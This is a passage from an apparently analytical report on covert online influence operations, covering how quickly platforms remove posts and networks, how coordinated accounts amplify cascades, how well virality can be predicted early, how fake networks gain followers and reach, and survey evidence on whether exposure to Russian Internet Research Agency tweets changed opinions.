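| January 4 to 11 | 1,171 | about the same | 25.8% |
| January 12 to 15 | 2,300 | 24 hours (mean 152 hours) | 14.9% |
| January 12 to 15, only posts more than 30 hours old | 1,075 | over 30 hours | 0.60% |

On these pages, 90% of all engagement with posts came within 30 hours. Removal at 21 hours, which is quick for a moderation system, therefore prevented only about a fifth of the engagement the posts would have received in normal weeks. This reduction falls between the 24-hour harm reductions that Schneider and Rizoiu's formula gives for their two hashtags, although the formula counts tweets and the Facebook study counts reactions.

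In the last row, the platform had to change its rules before it could remove the posts. On January 11, Facebook announced that it would remove posts containing the slogan "Stop the Steal". It then took down many older posts, most of them from around January 6, but by then almost everyone who was going to react to them had done so. The removals may have had other benefits, such as signaling that Facebook would enforce the rule, but the study doesn't measure these.

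The researchers called a post viral if it collected at least 14,600 reactions, shares and comments. In the normal weeks Facebook removed only 61 viral posts, but they accounted for 44.8% of the engagement with all the posts it removed. They stayed up slightly longer than the others, with a median of 24 hours. In the hour before its typical removal time, a viral post gained an average of 1,583 engagements and an ordinary post 7.5, so an hour's delay allowed about 200 times as much engagement with a viral post.

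The study gives only a rough estimate of the benefit. A post could have stayed up for as much as 24 hours after its last appearance in the records, so the true median delay may have been well over 21 hours and the prevented share lower than 21.2%. The researchers stress this bias, but daily checks also bias the estimate in the other direction because they miss many posts that Facebook removed within hours, and those removals presumably prevented the most. Facebook says that it deletes up to 90% of violating content before people are likely to see it. Page owners may also have deleted some posts themselves, but the researchers attribute most removals to Facebook because the timing followed the same pattern on many unrelated pages.

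The results also offer a partial check on Graffius's Facebook figure. Within a day, 78.1% of ordinary posts and 55.2% of viral posts had reached at least 80% of their lifetime engagement. This is consistent with a half-life of 86 or 105 minutes, but equally consistent with one of several hours. The results apply even less directly to covert networks, because the posts came from established pages with large followings, which most fake accounts don't have.

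### Where coordinated accounts sit in a cascade

An operator without a following can try to make up for it by having many accounts reshare the same post. In *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter*, Cinelli, Cresci and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in the British election cascades that Di Marco and colleagues also used. They classified accounts as coordinated if their retweeting histories were unusually similar, which identified 1,192 of the 205,277 accounts that had retweeted. As in Di Marco and colleagues' study, some of these may have belonged to party activists. None of the original tweets came from a coordinated account, so the data show how such accounts amplify other people's tweets.

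Coordinated accounts were nearer the start of the retweet chain, at an average level of 1.26 compared with 1.56 for other accounts. Someone who retweets the author directly is at level 1, and someone who retweets that person is at level 2. Coordinated accounts also acted sooner, on average 259 minutes after the original tweet compared with 354, and each drew slightly more retweets of its own (0.61 compared with 0.53). The cascades in which they made up a large share of the accounts were mainly small. Cinelli and colleagues conclude that coordination helps a message at the beginning and that ordinary users drive any later growth.

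On this view, a platform has to remove the amplifying accounts within the first few hours to change a post's outcome. Averages of four to six hours may make the process look slower than it was, since a few very late retweets can raise an average a lot. In *Unmasking Coordination*, Yu and Wu (2026) found a much shorter delay, with accounts in coordinated groups following their leaders after about 30 minutes on average in 685,491 tweets with the hashtag #russia. But they identified the groups partly by how closely in time the accounts posted, so some of that speed comes from the method.

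The study's best-known result concerns how many coordinated accounts are worth using. For each cascade, Cinelli and colleagues compared the share of coordinated accounts, x, with the share of links that joined a coordinated account to an ordinary one. They fitted this curve:

share of mixed links = 0.578 × (1 − e^(−3.1x))

About 15% of links are mixed when 10% of accounts are coordinated, and 31% are mixed when 25% are coordinated. The share then grows more slowly, to 46% when half the accounts are coordinated and 52% when three-quarters are. The researchers interpret this as a saturation point at about 50%, beyond which additional accounts draw in no more real people. If so, an operator gains little from sheer numbers, and platforms need to be able to find small groups.

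The evidence for saturation is weaker than it sounds. A retweet between a coordinated account and an ordinary one counts as a mixed link whichever account did the retweeting. Every cascade in the data starts with an ordinary author, and most coordinated accounts retweeted that author directly, so many of the mixed links do not show real people being drawn in. The curve also comes from comparing different cascades, not from an experiment that added accounts to a cascade. And once most of the accounts in a cascade are coordinated, few ordinary ones are left to form links with, so some flattening is bound to occur.

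A second measure in the same study is more relevant to platforms. It counts the ordinary accounts whose path back to the author runs through a coordinated account, and which might therefore never have seen the tweet without one. In one cascade of 911 accounts, 108 were coordinated, and 82% of the ordinary accounts depended on them. In another, 16 of the 20 accounts were coordinated, and no ordinary account depended on them. Cinelli and colleagues found no consistent pattern, and removing the coordinated accounts did not reliably break up a cascade. The paths are partly guesswork because Twitter doesn't report whose retweet a person saw. The researchers assumed it was the most recent one from somebody the person followed.

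### Predicting which cascades will grow

Platforms could more easily remove the right posts early if they could tell which cascades will become large. About a decade ago, there were serious doubts that this was possible. Large cascades are rare, so a model that always predicts a small one is nearly always right. Salganik, Dodds and Watts had also shown in an experiment that the same content can become popular in one group and fail in another.

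Cheng, Adamic and colleagues (2014), in *Can Cascades be Predicted?*, waited until a cascade had k reshares and then predicted whether it would reach the median final size of all cascades with at least k reshares. By definition, half of them do, so guessing is right 50% of the time at any k.

In practice, the question is whether the cascade will double. Cascade sizes roughly follow a power law, in which the number of cascades of size s is proportional to 1/s^α. Among cascades that have reached k reshares, the share that goes on to reach at least m times k is then

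share = 1 / m^(α − 1)

Setting this share to one half gives a median final size of 2^(1/(α − 1)) × k. Cheng and colleagues estimated α at about 2.1, so the median is about 2k. If α is 2, the formula also implies that one in ten cascades that reach 5 reshares goes on to reach 50, and one in 200 reaches 1,000.

They tested this on 150,572 public photos that people and pages had uploaded to Facebook in June 2013, each with at least five reshares, and followed them for 28 days. After a photo's first five reshares, their model predicted whether it would reach ten with 79.5% accuracy. They also tested each type of information separately.

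| Information the model used | Accuracy after five reshares |
|---|---|
| Everything | 79.5% |
| Timing only, such as how quickly the reshares came | 78.0% |
| The people who reshared, such as their number of friends | 73.0% |
| Everything except timing | 72.2% |
| Structure, such as whether reshares came straight from the original | 67.1% |
| The original poster | 63.7% |
| The photo and its caption | 55.8% |

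The timing of early reshares alone predicts a cascade's growth nearly as well as all the features combined, while content predicts it only slightly better than guessing. A platform that wants to judge conduct can therefore estimate a post's reach without reading it. Wide, shallow cascades grew more often than narrow, deep ones. Cheng and colleagues could also use the early reshares of several separate cascades of the same photo to predict which would become the largest. So an outcome that varies from one audience to another, as in the earlier experiment, can still be predictable once the cascade has begun.

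Their predictions of whether a cascade would double in size became more accurate as k, the number of reshares observed, increased. A platform can therefore predict whether a cascade will go from 25 to 50 reshares better than whether it will go from 5 to 10. In a variant, they took only cascades that reached a minimum size, such as 100 reshares, and used the first k reshares to predict which would exceed the group's median size. Accuracy rose linearly with k up to the minimum size, with no point after which extra reshares stopped adding much. Because each reshare adds about the same accuracy, when a platform should stop waiting depends on how much harm each further reshare does.

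The same variant showed that larger cascades are harder to tell apart. Given the same number of early reshares, a model is much less accurate at predicting which cascades of over 1,000 reshares will pass 2,000 than which cascades of over 100 will pass 200. This is consistent with the finding that accuracy improves with k, because a model that has seen all 1,000 reshares has a good chance of predicting the next 1,000, while the first 25 reshares of a cascade that will reach 1,000 contain little information about whether it will reach 2,000. Early prediction can therefore identify the posts that will stay small, but it is poor at ranking the largest ones, which would be the most useful ranking for a moderator.

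These results may not apply to covert networks. Pages started 81% of the cascades, and accuracy was above 80% for these but slightly under 70% for cascades started by individual users, and fake personas pose as individual users. Cheng and colleagues also excluded any photo that disappeared during the 28 days, which would include any that Facebook removed.

### What recent predictors achieve

*Early Multimodal Prediction of Cross-Lingual Meme Virality on Reddit* (Dogan, Dethlefs and Chakraborty, 2025) examines how many minutes a meme must be observed before a model can predict whether it will go viral. The researchers tracked 46,578 memes from 25 Reddit communities and classed 4.73% of them as viral. They trained their model on posts from March to mid-May 2025 and tested it on posts from the second half of May, because a platform would also have to predict the spread of new posts from earlier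 ones. The main score, PR AUC, is roughly the share of the model's viral predictions that are right, averaged over stricter and looser cutoffs for calling a meme viral. Guessing would score about 0.05.

The model scored 0.43 after observing a post for 30 minutes, 0.54 after an hour, 0.65 after two hours and 0.80 after seven. Models that used only the meme's images, text and context scored no higher than about 0.13. In the first half hour, the author's record and the community supplied around 60% of the model's information, and the speed of reactions supplied only 18%. After seven hours, speed supplied 58%. So the best early evidence of how far a post will spread is who posted it and where, which agrees with OpenAI's explanation for the uneven reach of AI-written posts.

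These scores probably overstate the model's performance a little. Dogan and colleagues defined "viral" by a combined score that includes how fast a post took off, and speed is also one of the model's inputs. They also discarded posts that moderators had removed, which are the posts a platform would most want to predict.

Prediction may work less well on false stories. *From Veracity to Diffusion* (Savatteri, Vidal-Gorène and Cafiero, 2025) tested whether the likes on the first few tweets about a news story were enough to predict if the story would end up in the top 5% for likes. Fact-checkers had labeled each story real or fake. The study measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen top-5% story above a randomly chosen story from the rest, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For real stories, AUC rose from 0.685 with one tweet to 0.907 with ten, but for fake stories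 it fell from 0.661 to 0.537.

More information would not normally make a prediction worse, so this could be noise. The comparison between fake and real stories is also not quite even, because a fake story needed only about 2,800 likes to reach the top 5%, while a real one needed over 59,000. More tweets did improve the model's score modestly, from 0.574 to 0.665, when it only had to separate the more popular half of the fake stories from the rest. The like counts are probably totals recorded long after the tweets were posted, so a platform making predictions in real time would have less information than the model had.

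Savatteri and colleagues also tested prediction at publication, before anyone had reacted. On a second collection of news articles, their best model combined the text with the outlet's usual engagement. About half of the articles it flagged became very popular, and these made up 23% of all the very popular articles. A human moderator could use such a list, but would miss about three-quarters of the popular articles.

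Many published accuracy figures for cascade prediction are too optimistic. In *From Leakage to Fidelity*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain that researchers usually split cascades into training and test sets at random, so a model can learn from events that happened after the ones it has to predict. When they split the data by date instead, the errors of existing models rose sharply. The effect was largest on a dataset of scientific citations, where one model looked 151% better with the random split than with the split by date. On social media data, even the best model was typically off by a factor of two to three when predicting how many new shares a cascade would get in the next period.

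The standard tests also allow long observation periods. According to *AutoCas* (2025), a common setup has a model observe the first half hour or hour of a post's spread on Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter, and predict its size after 24 hours. For Twitter, the usual task is to observe a hashtag for one or two days and predict its size after 32 days. That is much too slow for a single tweet, although it could help with a topic that an operator keeps alive for weeks. The data are also old, with Twitter hashtags from 2012 and Weibo posts from 2016.

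Language models haven't clearly improved early prediction so far. *Predicting Post Virality with Temporal Cross-Attention over Trend Signals* (2026) cites a test on 25,000 Reddit posts in which models trained specifically for the task did better than language models given only instructions. It also notes that methods that watch only the platform can't foresee a surge set off by outside events. Influence operations often try to exploit such events. A newer benchmark, *Benchmarking Multi-Modal Graph-based Social Media Popularity Prediction* (2026), tests how well a language model can predict a conversation's final size and shape from its opening and the outcomes of similar conversations.

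### How much has passed when a prediction arrives

The half-life data allow a rough estimate of what each extra hour of watching costs. Pfeffer and colleagues fitted two types of curve to the views of tweets, one of them logarithmic. With a constant of 0.17, which fits their published figures, the logarithmic curve gives the share of its first-day views that a typical tweet has collected after t minutes:

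share = ln(0.17t + 1) / ln(0.17 × 1,440 + 1)

This gives 27% at 20 minutes and 49% at 79.5 minutes. The measured values are 27% and 50%. The table lists it alongside the scores of Dogan and colleagues' meme predictor.

| Time spent watching | Predictor's score (PR AUC) | First-day views a typical tweet already has |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 0.43 | 33% |
| 1 hour | 0.54 | 44% |
| 2 hours | 0.65 | 56% |
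| 4 hours | 0.72 | 68% |
| 7 hours | 0.80 | 78% |

The two columns come from different platforms, so the table shows the trade-off only roughly. On a fast platform, a typical post has already had most of its first-day audience by the time a predictor is reasonably reliable. Viral posts probably have more of their audience still to come, since on Facebook they took longer than ordinary posts to collect their engagement. A video feed would also allow more time.

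A platform seems better placed to catch large cascades early if it counts reshares instead of minutes. A photo that will eventually get 1,000 reshares has had only a tenth of them when it reaches 100. In Cheng and colleagues' data, 11% of the cascades from pages and 2% of those from users reached 100 reshares, so reviewing every post at that point would catch every very large cascade early and skip the great majority of posts, without any prediction. A predictor could still improve on this rule by moving the fastest-growing posts up the review queue. But reviewers would have to act quickly, because a fast cascade can go from 100 to 1,000 reshares while the post waits.

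If TikTok sent one video in a thousand to human reviewers, they would have about 269,000 to check every day. This workload is a serious constraint, so an early prediction is more useful for triggering a mild, easily reversed measure, like the circuit breakers that Bak-Coleman and colleagues modeled, than for deciding on removal. *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* similarly proposes that Facebook recommend new posts more slowly, to give moderators more time, and that people check the few posts that seem likely to go viral before they do.

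Coordinated networks make cascades harder to predict because an operator with a few hundred accounts can fake the most informative early signals, which are how quickly the first reshares arrive and who makes them. This could work against the operator, since a burst of fake reshares would make a post look likely to go viral and bring it to a reviewer sooner. It could also waste reviewers' time on posts that no real person would have seen. A platform could limit the problem by ignoring reshares from accounts it already suspects, but it could do this for a new network only after the accounts had been active enough to reveal their coordination. If accounts generally follow their leaders after about half an hour, as in Yu and Wu's data, the first signs of coordination would appear at about the same time as the first weak predictions, when a typical tweet has had a third of its first-day views.

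## How accounts gain followers and what that adds to reach

The closest thing to a controlled comparison of how follower count affects views comes from an operation that OpenAI nicknamed "Fish Food". A ChatGPT user linked to Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has 1.4 million subscribers, asked for seven tweets in a single prompt. OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. The most-viewed tweet had over 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least-viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers.

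Follower counts can explain most of the 2,600-fold gap in views. The quality of the writing is unlikely to explain it, since one model wrote all the tweets in response to one request. The larger account had about 725 times as many followers, so if views rose in proportion to followers, its tweet would have drawn about 41,000 views, but it drew more than three times that.

Six tweets are too few to establish much more. They weren't randomly assigned to accounts, their texts differed, and OpenAI counted the followers on January 26, 2026, which may have been some time after the tweets were posted. An account with more followers probably also posts more often and has more active readers. OpenAI gives figures only for the two extremes, so the four tweets in between may not fit the pattern. It also couldn't confirm how the texts got from ChatGPT to the accounts, none of which declared a link to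 Rybar. If the account with 600,000 followers belongs to someone outside the operation, the operator never had to build that audience, and taking down the operator's own accounts would leave it in place.

If followers matter this much, how early platforms must take down networks depends partly on how operators gain followers and how many they usually have when caught.

### Audiences at the time of removal

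Most networks in the public record had very small audiences when platforms removed them. Meta's *Taking down coordinated inauthentic behavior from Russia and China* (Nimmo and Torrey, 2022) describes a Chinese network with about 20 Page followers and a much larger Russian one that impersonated European news sites. In 2024, Meta removed a network of invented Russian-language news brands (*Taking Action Against Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior in Moldova*). TikTok's figures are higher (The Irish Times, *TikTok discovers ‘covert influence operation’ targeting Ireland*, 2023; The Boston Globe, 2024).

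| Network | What the platform removed | Followers at removal | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese, aimed at the US and the Czech Republic, 2022 | 81 Facebook accounts, 8 Pages, 1 group, 2 Instagram accounts | About 20 on Pages, 250 in the group, fewer than 10 on Instagram | Nimmo and Torrey |
| Russian, fake news sites, 2022 | 1,633 Facebook accounts, 703 Pages, 1 group, 29 Instagram accounts | About 4,000 on Pages, 1,500 on Instagram | Nimmo and Torrey |
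| Moldova, 2024 | 7 Facebook accounts, 23 Pages, 1 group, 20 Instagram accounts | About 4,200 on Pages, 335,000 on Instagram | Meta |
| TikTok, aimed at Ireland, 2023 | 72 accounts | 94,743 | The Irish Times |
| TikTok, based in China, February 2024 | 16 accounts | 110,000 | The Boston Globe |

The number of accounts in a network is a poor guide to the size of its audience. The 16 Chinese TikTok accounts had 110,000 followers, an average of nearly 7,000 each, while the 703 Russian Pages averaged about six. TikTok (2024) removed 3,001 accounts from 15 operations in the first four months of 2024, an average of 200 per operation, so the Chinese network had few accounts by comparison. Some of them had impersonated celebrities or leading creators to attract people.

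Follower counts can also overstate a network's real audience. The vast majority of the Moldovan network's followers were outside Moldova. Meta took this as a sign of fake engagement, and its investigators linked the network to people behind a service selling likes and followers. The operators had also offered Moldovans money, food and concert tickets to follow them. Meta's conclusion that it acted before the network had an authentic audience is therefore plausible, despite the network's 335,000 Instagram followers. TikTok does not break down its follower figures in this way.

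A network's small audience, like a low Breakout Scale rating, can result from quick action by the platform or poor work by the operators. Poor work better explains the Chinese network's small audience. The network ran in four efforts from late 2021, most of which lasted only weeks. Its accounts posted rarely and during Chinese office hours, so two of its memes about American politics went up around 4 a.m. in the eastern United States. Each got one reaction. The Russian operators worked much harder and spent about $105,000 on advertisements, but Meta's automated systems had removed most of their accounts, Pages and ads before the investigation began, so the platform's speed may explain their small audience.

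On October 26, 2022, Twitter gave researchers data on six networks with technical links to China or Iran, most of them focused on that year's US midterm elections. In *Assessing Inauthentic Networks Commenting on the US Midterms*, DiResta, Cryst and colleagues (2022) counted 705,864 tweets, of which 592,333 (84%) had no likes.

| Twitter's label | Accounts | Tweets | Largest following reported for one account |
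|---|---|---|---|
| MENA1 (Iran) | 37 | 109,410 | Not given |
| MENA2 (Iran) | 16 | 24,579 | 24,319 |
| MENA3 (Iran) | 5 | 5,832 | 5,345 |
| APAC1 (China) | 3 | 396 | Just over 1,000 |
| APAC2 (China) | 22 | 255,604 | 26,473 |
| APAC3 (China) | 1,872 | 310,043 | Not given |

The 84% figure probably understates the networks' popularity slightly, because many of these tweets were retweets, and Twitter credits a like on a retweet to the original author. Popularity also varied widely around the average. MENA2 received about 1.36 million likes, or 55 per tweet, while APAC2 received about two per tweet. One MENA2 account, posing as a liberal American woman, had several dozen tweets with more than 5,000 reactions each.

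Her account used "follow-back" hashtags, which activists on the American left use to find like-minded people who will follow them in return. Accounts on the right do the same with "trains", which are lists of accounts to follow, and a MENA3 account gained its 5,345 followers while taking part in them. These communities regularly retweet posts that carry their hashtags, so a fake account that joins one gains followers who are already used to retweeting.

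Counting followers on one platform can also miss most of an audience. 10Votes, another MENA3 persona that posed as a progressive advocacy group, had only 2,244 Twitter followers. An account that appears to belong to the same persona had been active on Reddit since February 2021. It had earned a score of over 150,000 for well-received contributions and apparently helped moderate a political forum.

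DiResta and colleagues credited Twitter's staff with disrupting the six networks before they gained significant reach, but the data can't confirm this. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, DiResta later drew a more cautious lesson from the same data, that "evidence of effort is not evidence of impact". She applied it to X's 2026 announcement that it had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, some 200 of which had posted about American AI and energy policy. A researcher who reconstructed part of the accounts' activity found that it had essentially no audience. DiResta still favors removing failed operations, because networks left alone can build up legitimacy.

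Some networks fail to build much of an audience even over several years. Graphika and Stanford Internet Observatory's *Unheard Voice* examined covert campaigns that promoted pro-Western views in the Middle East and Central Asia over almost five years. According to Reason (2022), the campaigns' Facebook posts often had fewer than ten likes, and one of only two videos with significant views was a news item about an Uzbek farmer growing fruit in the desert.

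### How the Internet Research Agency grew its accounts

The best record of successful growth covers the Internet Research Agency's English-language Twitter accounts from 2015 to 2017. *Assembling the Networks and Audiences of Disinformation* (Zhang, Lukito and colleagues, 2021) examines the four accounts that other people retweeted most, two posing as conservatives and two as liberals. They grew from about 100 followers to more than 100,000 in roughly two years (Gambini, 2021, *Study finds legacy media boosted fake Russian Twitter accounts in 2016*).

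Retweets by strongly partisan users helped all four accounts gain followers. The two conservative accounts also gained followers when mainstream and hyperpartisan news sites embedded their tweets in stories, but the researchers found no such effect for the liberal ones. Operators can't count on that kind of help, so even skilled operators' accounts probably grow at very uneven rates.

These four were the best performers among about 2,700 accounts. In *Engaging with others*, Linvill and Warren followed the whole English-language operation and divided the life of its accounts into three periods. During the introductory period, which peaked in the fall of 2015, the accounts replied to prominent users in the communities the operators wanted them to join. Replies made up about 15% of an average account's earliest tweets and under 5% after its first thousand. In the growth period, which lasted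 until about August 2016, roughly half of the accounts' tweets were their own material and half were retweets of outsiders. Follower counts rose throughout.

In September and October 2016, the political accounts abruptly began tweeting far more. Over 90% of their posts were retweets of real people, most of whom had relatively few followers and shared the persona's politics. By May 2017, when many of the accounts stopped, the operation had retweeted more than 100,000 outside accounts. Linvill and Warren think the operators wanted to make these real users more prominent. If so, a takedown in the summer of 2016 would have removed the accounts after a year of preparation but before their main use. One in the spring of 2017 would have left the real users with whatever following the operation had helped them gain.

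The average number of followers per account rose steadily, but the median was flatter, especially for the left-wing personas, so a minority of accounts gained most of the audience. The researchers saw an account's follower count only on days when it tweeted, about 22% of the total, and assumed the count stayed the same in between. The average could also change without any account growing, because new accounts joined while others stopped tweeting.

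Accounts may not gain followers steadily. *Measuring the co-evolution of online engagement with (mis)information and its visibility* (2025) analyzed over 100 million retweets about COVID-19 from three years. Sources that drew a lot of engagement gained followers in sharp spikes around major events, such as the start of vaccination. Although these sources weren't covert networks, an operator who posts about politics faces the same swings in public attention. A takedown shortly before an election debate could therefore prevent much more growth than one shortly after it.

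### Whether early success breeds more

Operators often use their own accounts to like, share and comment on their posts. This is worthwhile only if apparent popularity attracts real people. Linvill (2021) found that the Internet Research Agency's accounts received more engagement on days when they received more of this support, but a good tweet could have caused both.

Randomized experiments avoid that problem. In *Social Influence Bias* (2013), Muchnik, Aral and Taylor gave randomly selected new comments on a news-sharing site one up-vote at the start. The next reader was 32% more likely to up-vote these comments than untouched ones, and their final scores were 25% higher on average. A false down-vote had no lasting effect because other readers corrected it.

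A year later, van de Rijt, Kang and colleagues tested the idea on four websites in *Field experiments of success-breeds-success dynamics*. They gave money to randomly chosen projects on the funding site Kickstarter, favorable ratings to product reviews on Epinions, awards to Wikipedia editors and signatures to petitions on Change.org. On every site, the recipients did better afterwards than similar people or projects that had received nothing, but larger gifts added little to the effect of small ones. The researchers concluded that such systems are less vulnerable to fabricated advantages than many had supposed.

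This is better evidence than the British election cascades that an operator gains little from using many accounts. A platform that removes most of the accounts inflating a post may therefore achieve little if a handful survive.

The experiments probably overstate how much fake endorsements help a typical network. The researchers boosted comments and projects that real people were already looking at, but a new fake Page may have no visitors to see the endorsements. In an operation that OpenAI called "Trolling Stone", fake accounts commented on articles that the operation itself had posted on Facebook Pages posing as Argentine news outlets. The Pages still had only a few hundred followers each, and a typical post received fewer than ten reactions. The experiments also measured votes, ratings and donations, so they don't show whether boosting one post helps an account grow over months.

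### Bought, hijacked and repurposed accounts

An operator can skip the growth stage by buying or stealing an account that already has followers. OpenAI's *Operation “VAGue Focus”* (2025) describes a probable example. An X account called Focus Lens News posed as an independent European news outlet and had 17,000 followers. The account was created under another name in November 2014, tweeted for three days and then went silent until mid-2024. OpenAI considered this pattern typical of accounts that have been compromised and reused, and warned against taking the follower count at face value.

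The purchase, if it was one, doesn't seem to have helped much, since none of the operation's accounts gained significant authentic engagement. People who followed a different account ten years earlier may have left the site or have no interest in geopolitics, and some of those followers may never have been real people.

Other operators repurposed accounts that had few followers. In OpenAI's "No Bell" case, a Facebook Page called Kenya Watchtower was originally called Farmtown5, which suggests that the operator acquired it from an unrelated supplier. One Page in that network had about 3,000 followers when Meta removed it, while three newly created ones had almost none. Some accounts in Twitter's APAC3 dataset dated from 2009, although nearly all the network's activity began in December 2021. Linvill and Warren likewise found that many Internet Research Agency accounts had sat idle for years,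 so they dated each account from its first tweet. Measuring detection latency from an account's creation date could make a platform look years slower than it was.

A hijacked account can reach many people if its audience is still active. From June to October 2020, a group in Kosovo used one compromised comedy Page and six fake user accounts to post memes and links to copies of Fox News articles, apparently to make money from clicks. *How deceptive online networks reached millions in the US 2020 elections* (Appel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that the group reached about 10.5 million American adults on Facebook.

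### Reach beyond followers

The number of people who saw a network's posts measures its reach much better than its follower count does. The researchers worked with Meta, which records who sees each post, and counted a view whenever a post was on screen for more than a quarter of a second. They covered 49 networks active between June 2020 and February 2021, 13 with political aims and 36 that seemed to use politics to make money. Together the networks reached at least 37 million adults on Facebook, 15% of its active American users, and 3 million on Instagram.

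Three of the 49 networks accounted for over 70% of the people reached, while eight reached fewer than 1,000 people on Facebook. The table shows the three largest on Facebook and a fourth that spread differently. The columns overlap because some people saw posts by both routes.

| Network on Facebook | Saw posts directly from the network's accounts | Saw posts through outsiders' reshares | Total reached |
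|---|---|---|---|
| Rally Forge, a US marketing firm | 1.3 million | 13.0 million | 13.4 million |
| The Kosovo group | 3.6 million | 7.7 million | 10.5 million |
| A second network run for profit | 0.5 million | 9.4 million | 9.7 million |
| A third network run for profit | 2.3 million | 0.2 million | 2.4 million |

The three largest networks reached most of their audience through people outside the network who reshared their posts. Under 6% of the Facebook users who saw any of the material reshared it, but each reshare showed a post to people who had never followed or friended a fake account. An operator's own following can therefore be a small fraction of its reach, as with Rally Forge, which reached ten times as many people indirectly as directly.

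An account still needs to reach some real people to start the process. Rally Forge bought much of its initial exposure, spending about $1.15 million on Facebook ads, though perhaps over a longer period than the study covered. The Kosovo group got its initial exposure through its stolen Page. On Instagram, where resharing works differently, a network run from Mexico and Venezuela reached 2.8 million people directly.

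Appel and colleagues also checked users whom an earlier experiment had randomly assigned to a feed without reshares. These users saw less of the networks' material, but they also used Facebook less, and too few of them had encountered the networks for the researchers to separate the effect of removing reshares from the effect of using Facebook less. So the evidence that reshares spread the networks' material comes from tracing who saw what, rather than from an experiment that removed reshares.

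The study relies on Meta to identify the networks and their accounts. It omits undetected networks, data that no longer existed, and comments, which Rally Forge used heavily, so the true reach was probably higher. For most people, however, the exposure was slight. Among survey participants who saw any of this material in the 41 days before the election, it made up an average of 0.3% of the political content they viewed on Facebook. Surveys and experiments address the separate question of whether such exposure changes minds.

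### How growth changes the deadline

In the earlier calculation for a 180-day campaign, a takedown halfway through prevents about three-quarters of the total reach if daily reach grows in proportion to the network's age. The same reasoning can be used to work out how much a purchased audience changes the deadline for a takedown.

Suppose that a network starts with no followers and gains g of them every day. It posts p times a day, and a share s of its followers see each post. On day t it has g × t followers, who together see p × s × g × t posts that day. Adding up the days until removal on day T gives

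total views = p × s × g × T² / 2

Views therefore rise with the square of time, and removal on day 30 instead of day 90 cuts them ninefold. If the operator instead buys F followers on the first day and gains no more, the total is

total views = p × s × F × T

and the same early removal cuts it only threefold.

Suppose two networks each post five times a day and 10% of their followers see each post. That rate is between the roughly 7% and 25% implied by the views per follower of the two Fish Food accounts. One network gains 100 followers a day. The other buys 4,500 followers at the start, which gives both networks the same total views by day 90.

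| Removal on | Views, growing audience | Share of 90-day total | Views, bought audience | Share of 90-day total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 10 | 2,500 | 1% | 22,500 | 11% |
| Day 30 | 22,500 | 11% | 67,500 | 33% |
| Day 60 | 90,000 | 44% | 135,000 | 67% |
| Day 90 | 202,500 | 100% | 202,500 | 100% |

Each further day of delay allows 2,250 more views for a network with a bought audience, however long it has been running. For a network with a growing audience, it allows about 500 on day 10 and 4,500 on day 90, overtaking the bought audience on day 45. A platform that finds two new networks should therefore deal first with the one whose accounts came with real followers. If both have run for two months, the growing network is more urgent, provided that it is still growing.

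The most successful Internet Research Agency accounts multiplied their following about a thousandfold in two years. If they had gained the same number of followers each day, they would have had about 50,000 after one year, and a takedown then would have come after 25% of their two-year total of views. If they had instead grown by a constant percentage, doubling roughly every ten weeks, they would have had only about 3,200 followers after one year, and a takedown would have come after 3% of the views. Public figures are available only for the start and end of the period, so the actual growth could have fallen between these two patterns or outside them.

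The squared-time rule could be wrong in practice because views may rise faster than followers. If the two Fish Food accounts are typical, the ninefold difference becomes about elevenfold, but two accounts are very weak evidence for a rule. Reshares by outsiders could also raise or lower the figure, because one widely shared post can bring in more views than months of steady posting.

Second, view counts include repeat views by the same people. People who saw the 49 networks' posts saw an average of about five on Facebook and 23 on Instagram. On Instagram, 1% of active users accounted for 96% of the views. Some of the views that an early takedown prevents would therefore have come from people who had already seen the network's posts, and preventing those views matters less if the first few exposures cause most of the harm.

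The third is timing. The formula treats each day's views as equally important, but some operators work toward a date. DFRLab's *TikTok accounts use AI-generated videos to incite anti-government protests in Moldova* (2026) describes at least 25 accounts that seemed to be working together to bring people out for protests on March 25, which did not take place. Views on March 26 are nearly worthless to such an operator, so any takedown has to come before the date, however few followers the accounts have.

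## Surveys and experiments on whether exposure changes opinions

Preventing people from seeing an operation's posts limits its influence only if seeing them would have changed something. The best evidence on this comes from studies of the Internet Research Agency, because Twitter gave researchers lists of the agency's accounts. Two teams used the lists to link Americans' survey answers to their contact with the accounts, and neither found that the contact had changed people's opinions.

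### Who had the Russian tweets in their feeds

*Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) tracked 1,496 American Twitter users through the 2016 presidential campaign. The polling firm YouGov surveyed them in April and late October, then asked after the election how they had voted. The researchers also collected 1.2 billion tweets from the accounts these users followed. They counted a Russian tweet as an exposure if it could have appeared in a user's feed, whether or not the user noticed it.

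About 63% of the users had at least one Russian tweet in their feeds, which would be some 32 million Americans. But 1% of the users accounted for 70% of the exposures, and 10% for 98%. The study's totals imply that the most exposed 1%, about 15 people, had roughly 140 Russian tweets a day in their feeds, while the least exposed 90% averaged around ten in eight months. Users who called themselves strong Republicans had nine times as many exposures as Democrats or independents. In the last month of the campaign, the average user's feed held four Russian tweets a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.

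Eady and colleagues then checked whether people with more exposure had changed more between the surveys. They found almost no relationship on 18 measures of political positions and of how far apart the candidates seemed. For 17 of the 18, they could rule out a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations, equivalent to moving a person from the middle of the population to about the 58th percentile, but they could have missed a smaller one.

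The estimated effect on voting was 0.18 percentage points away from Trump, with a 90% interval from 1.15 points away from him to 0.78 points toward him. The upper end applies only to Twitter users, about a fifth of American adults. Across the whole electorate, it would mean that about 0.16% of voters switched sides, changing the margin by about 0.3 points, which is less than the 0.77 points by which Trump won Wisconsin.

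Bail, Guay and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency’s impact on the political attitudes*, studied 1,239 Republicans and Democrats who used Twitter at least three times a week. They surveyed these users in October and November 2017 and looked for interactions with the agency's accounts, such as liking a tweet, following an account or following someone who mentioned one. Only 44 people had their first interaction between the two surveys. These 44 showed no significant change on six measures, including feelings about the other party and opinions on issues, compared with 1,106 people who had no interactions.

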